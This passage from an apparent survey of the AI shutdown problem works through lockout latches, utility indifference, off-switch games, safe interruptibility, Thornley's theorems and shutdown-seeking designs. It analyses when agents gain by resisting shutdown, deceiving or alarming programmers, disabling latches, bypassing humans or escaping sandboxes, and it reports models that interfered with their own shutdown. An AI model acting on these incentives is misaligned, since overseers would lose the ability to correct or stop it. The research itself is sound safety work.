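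Permanence can also deter an agent from breaking the rules. Suppose a forbidden action would gain the agent 6, but the monitor would catch it half the time, before the agent gained anything. With a two-period pause, the agent can expect to gain 3 and lose 1, so the attempt is worthwhile. With a permanent lockout, the expected loss rises to 50, so the agent has good reason not to try.

This deterrent works only if good behaviour keeps the agent safe from a lockout. If the monitor gives one false alarm in every thousand checks and each one trips the latch, the chance of a false lockout passes 10 per cent after 106 checks. Beyond that point, even an agent that never planned to do anything forbidden is better off disabling the latch. A permanent lockout should therefore have an exceptionally reliable tripwire, both to preserve the agent's incentive to leave the latch alone and to limit the operator's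 costs.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests in which some leading models interfered with their own shutdown, and reports that clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour. Researchers have also looked for designs that would give an agent no reason to interfere.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off, despite the usual incentives to resist. In the paper's model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent earns one score for normal work and another for shutting down after the button is pressed.

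The second score, the one for shutting down, is hard to set. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers press the button half the time. By giving up 1 of those points, the agent can deceive the programmers so that they press it only one time in ten. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent averages 5 by being honest and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 by deceiving them, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent averages 15 by being honest, but it can give up 1 point to alarm the programmers so that they press the button nine times in ten, which raises its average to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent gains from neither trick only when shutting down is worth about the same as normal work.

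Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people stop it. Soares and colleagues tested a version that adds a correction to the shutdown score. If U_N is the score for normal work, U_S the score for shutting down and *a* the agent's first action, the correction is

f(*a*) = E[U_N | button not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | button pressed, *a*]

where E means the expected value. In the 100-period example, this compensates the agent by 100 for a permanent lockout and by 2 for a pause. It would spend nothing to avoid either, so the length of the lockout would no longer affect its incentives.

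Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this version. An agent with this correction behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't make even the smallest sacrifice to keep shutdown working in anything it builds. For example, if it writes the control software for a building site's heavy machinery and a working stop command would take an extra minute to add, it leaves the command out, and locking out the agent would then do nothing to stop the machines.

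The correction can also reward the agent for pressing its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is 10, and the agent expects 10 either way. An agent like this might lock itself out whenever its work went badly. Soares and colleagues concluded that they had no solution meeting all their requirements.

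### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a machine a different reason to accept shutdown, which is that it is unsure what people want. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. If U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the chance that the human allows it, then proposing the action is better than the best alternative by

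Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 6, because the human blocks it whenever it is harmful. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, proposing it is still worth 5. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should let the human decide as long as the human makes fewer mistakes than the robot would by acting alone. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good should therefore ignore a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

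Even when the human is perfectly rational, an AI may do better by sometimes bypassing them if each side knows something that the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI has code for deleting a user's files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. The AI can ask whether to run the code, but in this game it can't tell the user which kind of code it has. Old code on the new system does little harm, while new code on the old system crashes the computer. In the example, always asking is worth 1 on average. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, is worth 1.75, because the user can then infer from a question that the code is new. The AI could avoid the problem if it were able to describe the code.

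These games last for one round. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. The paper leaves repeated rounds to future work. Repeated rounds matter for a latch because a refusal today can end all later work.

Suppose the robot that is 60 per cent sure, paired with the human who is wrong one time in ten, expects its later work to be worth 100 to the human. If a refusal blocks only the one action, asking is worth 105 and acting alone is worth 102, so the robot asks. If every refusal also locks the robot out for good, and the human still judges each action on its own merits, asking is worth only 63. The robot now has a reason to bypass the human, even though it wants only what is best for that person. Its uncertainty about people's wishes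 gives it a reason to accept short stops, but the loss from a mistaken permanent lockout can outweigh that reason.

### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems learn from rewards, so an interruption can change their later behaviour even if they never reason about the interruption. Suppose a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes outdoors than for sorting them indoors, but its owner brings it inside whenever it rains. The robot may come to underestimate the reward for working outdoors and stay inside on dry days too. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in a 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents. They wanted an agent to end up behaving as if no interruptions would happen, so that it did not learn to avoid or seek them.

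Whether an agent must be modified to be safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Some methods update an action's value using the value of the best next action, even if the agent didn't take it. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not that value, so these methods are already safely interruptible under suitable conditions. Methods that learn from the action actually taken must be modified, because interruptions affect their estimates.

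These results concern agents that keep learning and exploring indefinitely, so interruptions must leave them enough opportunity to do both. A permanent lockout ends the agent's learning. It can still affect the next model if developers train it on records in which reward stopped after certain actions. They can avoid this by leaving the lockout out of the training data or marking it as an interruption.

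### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's central case is an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause a press. Most of the conditions are ordinary assumptions about rational choice, for example that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

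Thorstad objects that this leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may drop it when told to. A request can also change what the agent believes, because people who ask for a shutdown may know of a danger. Suppose a request convinces the 100-period agent that continuing has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm that it values at −20,000. The expected harm is 200, so the agent should accept even a permanent lockout to avoid it.

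This works only if the agent gives weight to harm done to people, or to their wishes. Thorstad argues that not always doing what people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts that an agent will ignore such a warning has to argue for it. His argument is weaker for an automatic latch, because a trip carries less information than a considered request. If nearly all trips are false alarms, as they would be if the latch closed every time a typical classifier blocked something, an agent could reasonably treat a trip as noise.

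Another response is to design agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid with a button that made the game longer. Ordinary agents tended to press the button and use the extra time to collect more coins. Agents trained to have no preference about length chose almost at random between a short game and a long one, and in either case collected nearly as many coins as possible.

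Thorstad's criticism is that such an agent passes up the longer game about half the time, however many coins it would bring. This loss comes with its indifference to shutdown. The agent wouldn't mind a latch that locked it out permanently, because that only makes its run shorter. But if its designers count paused time as part of the run, a run of 100 periods with a pause is as long as one without, and the agent would prefer the one without. It could then resist a two-period pause but accept a permanent lockout, the reverse of the agent that adds up its periods.

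### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a button between them that shuts it off. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers also lets the system reach the button. For example, the designers could set up a public website and shut the system down as soon as it visits. A system that gains unrestricted internet access can then achieve its primary goal immediately, while a weaker system can't reach the button and does the useful work instead.

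*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, also treats such a system as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. The main worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that a system seeking shutdown might manipulate people or behave badly so that they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer suggests reducing the incentive by promising the system a shutdown in return for good work.

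Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous system:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

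Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and each can fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model may skip the level that should have triggered the warning. A system trained to complete every task might finish its work before pressing the button. The last assumption requires people to resist the same pressure that makes them reset a latch too early.

The scheme also depends on what happens after the shutdown. Conitzer worries that the system might first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If it expected its developers to switch it back on, it would have more reason to do this, or to destroy the backups they could restore it from. For this system, a permanent lockout is the reward, and the prospect of a restart gives it a reason to do damage before it presses the button.
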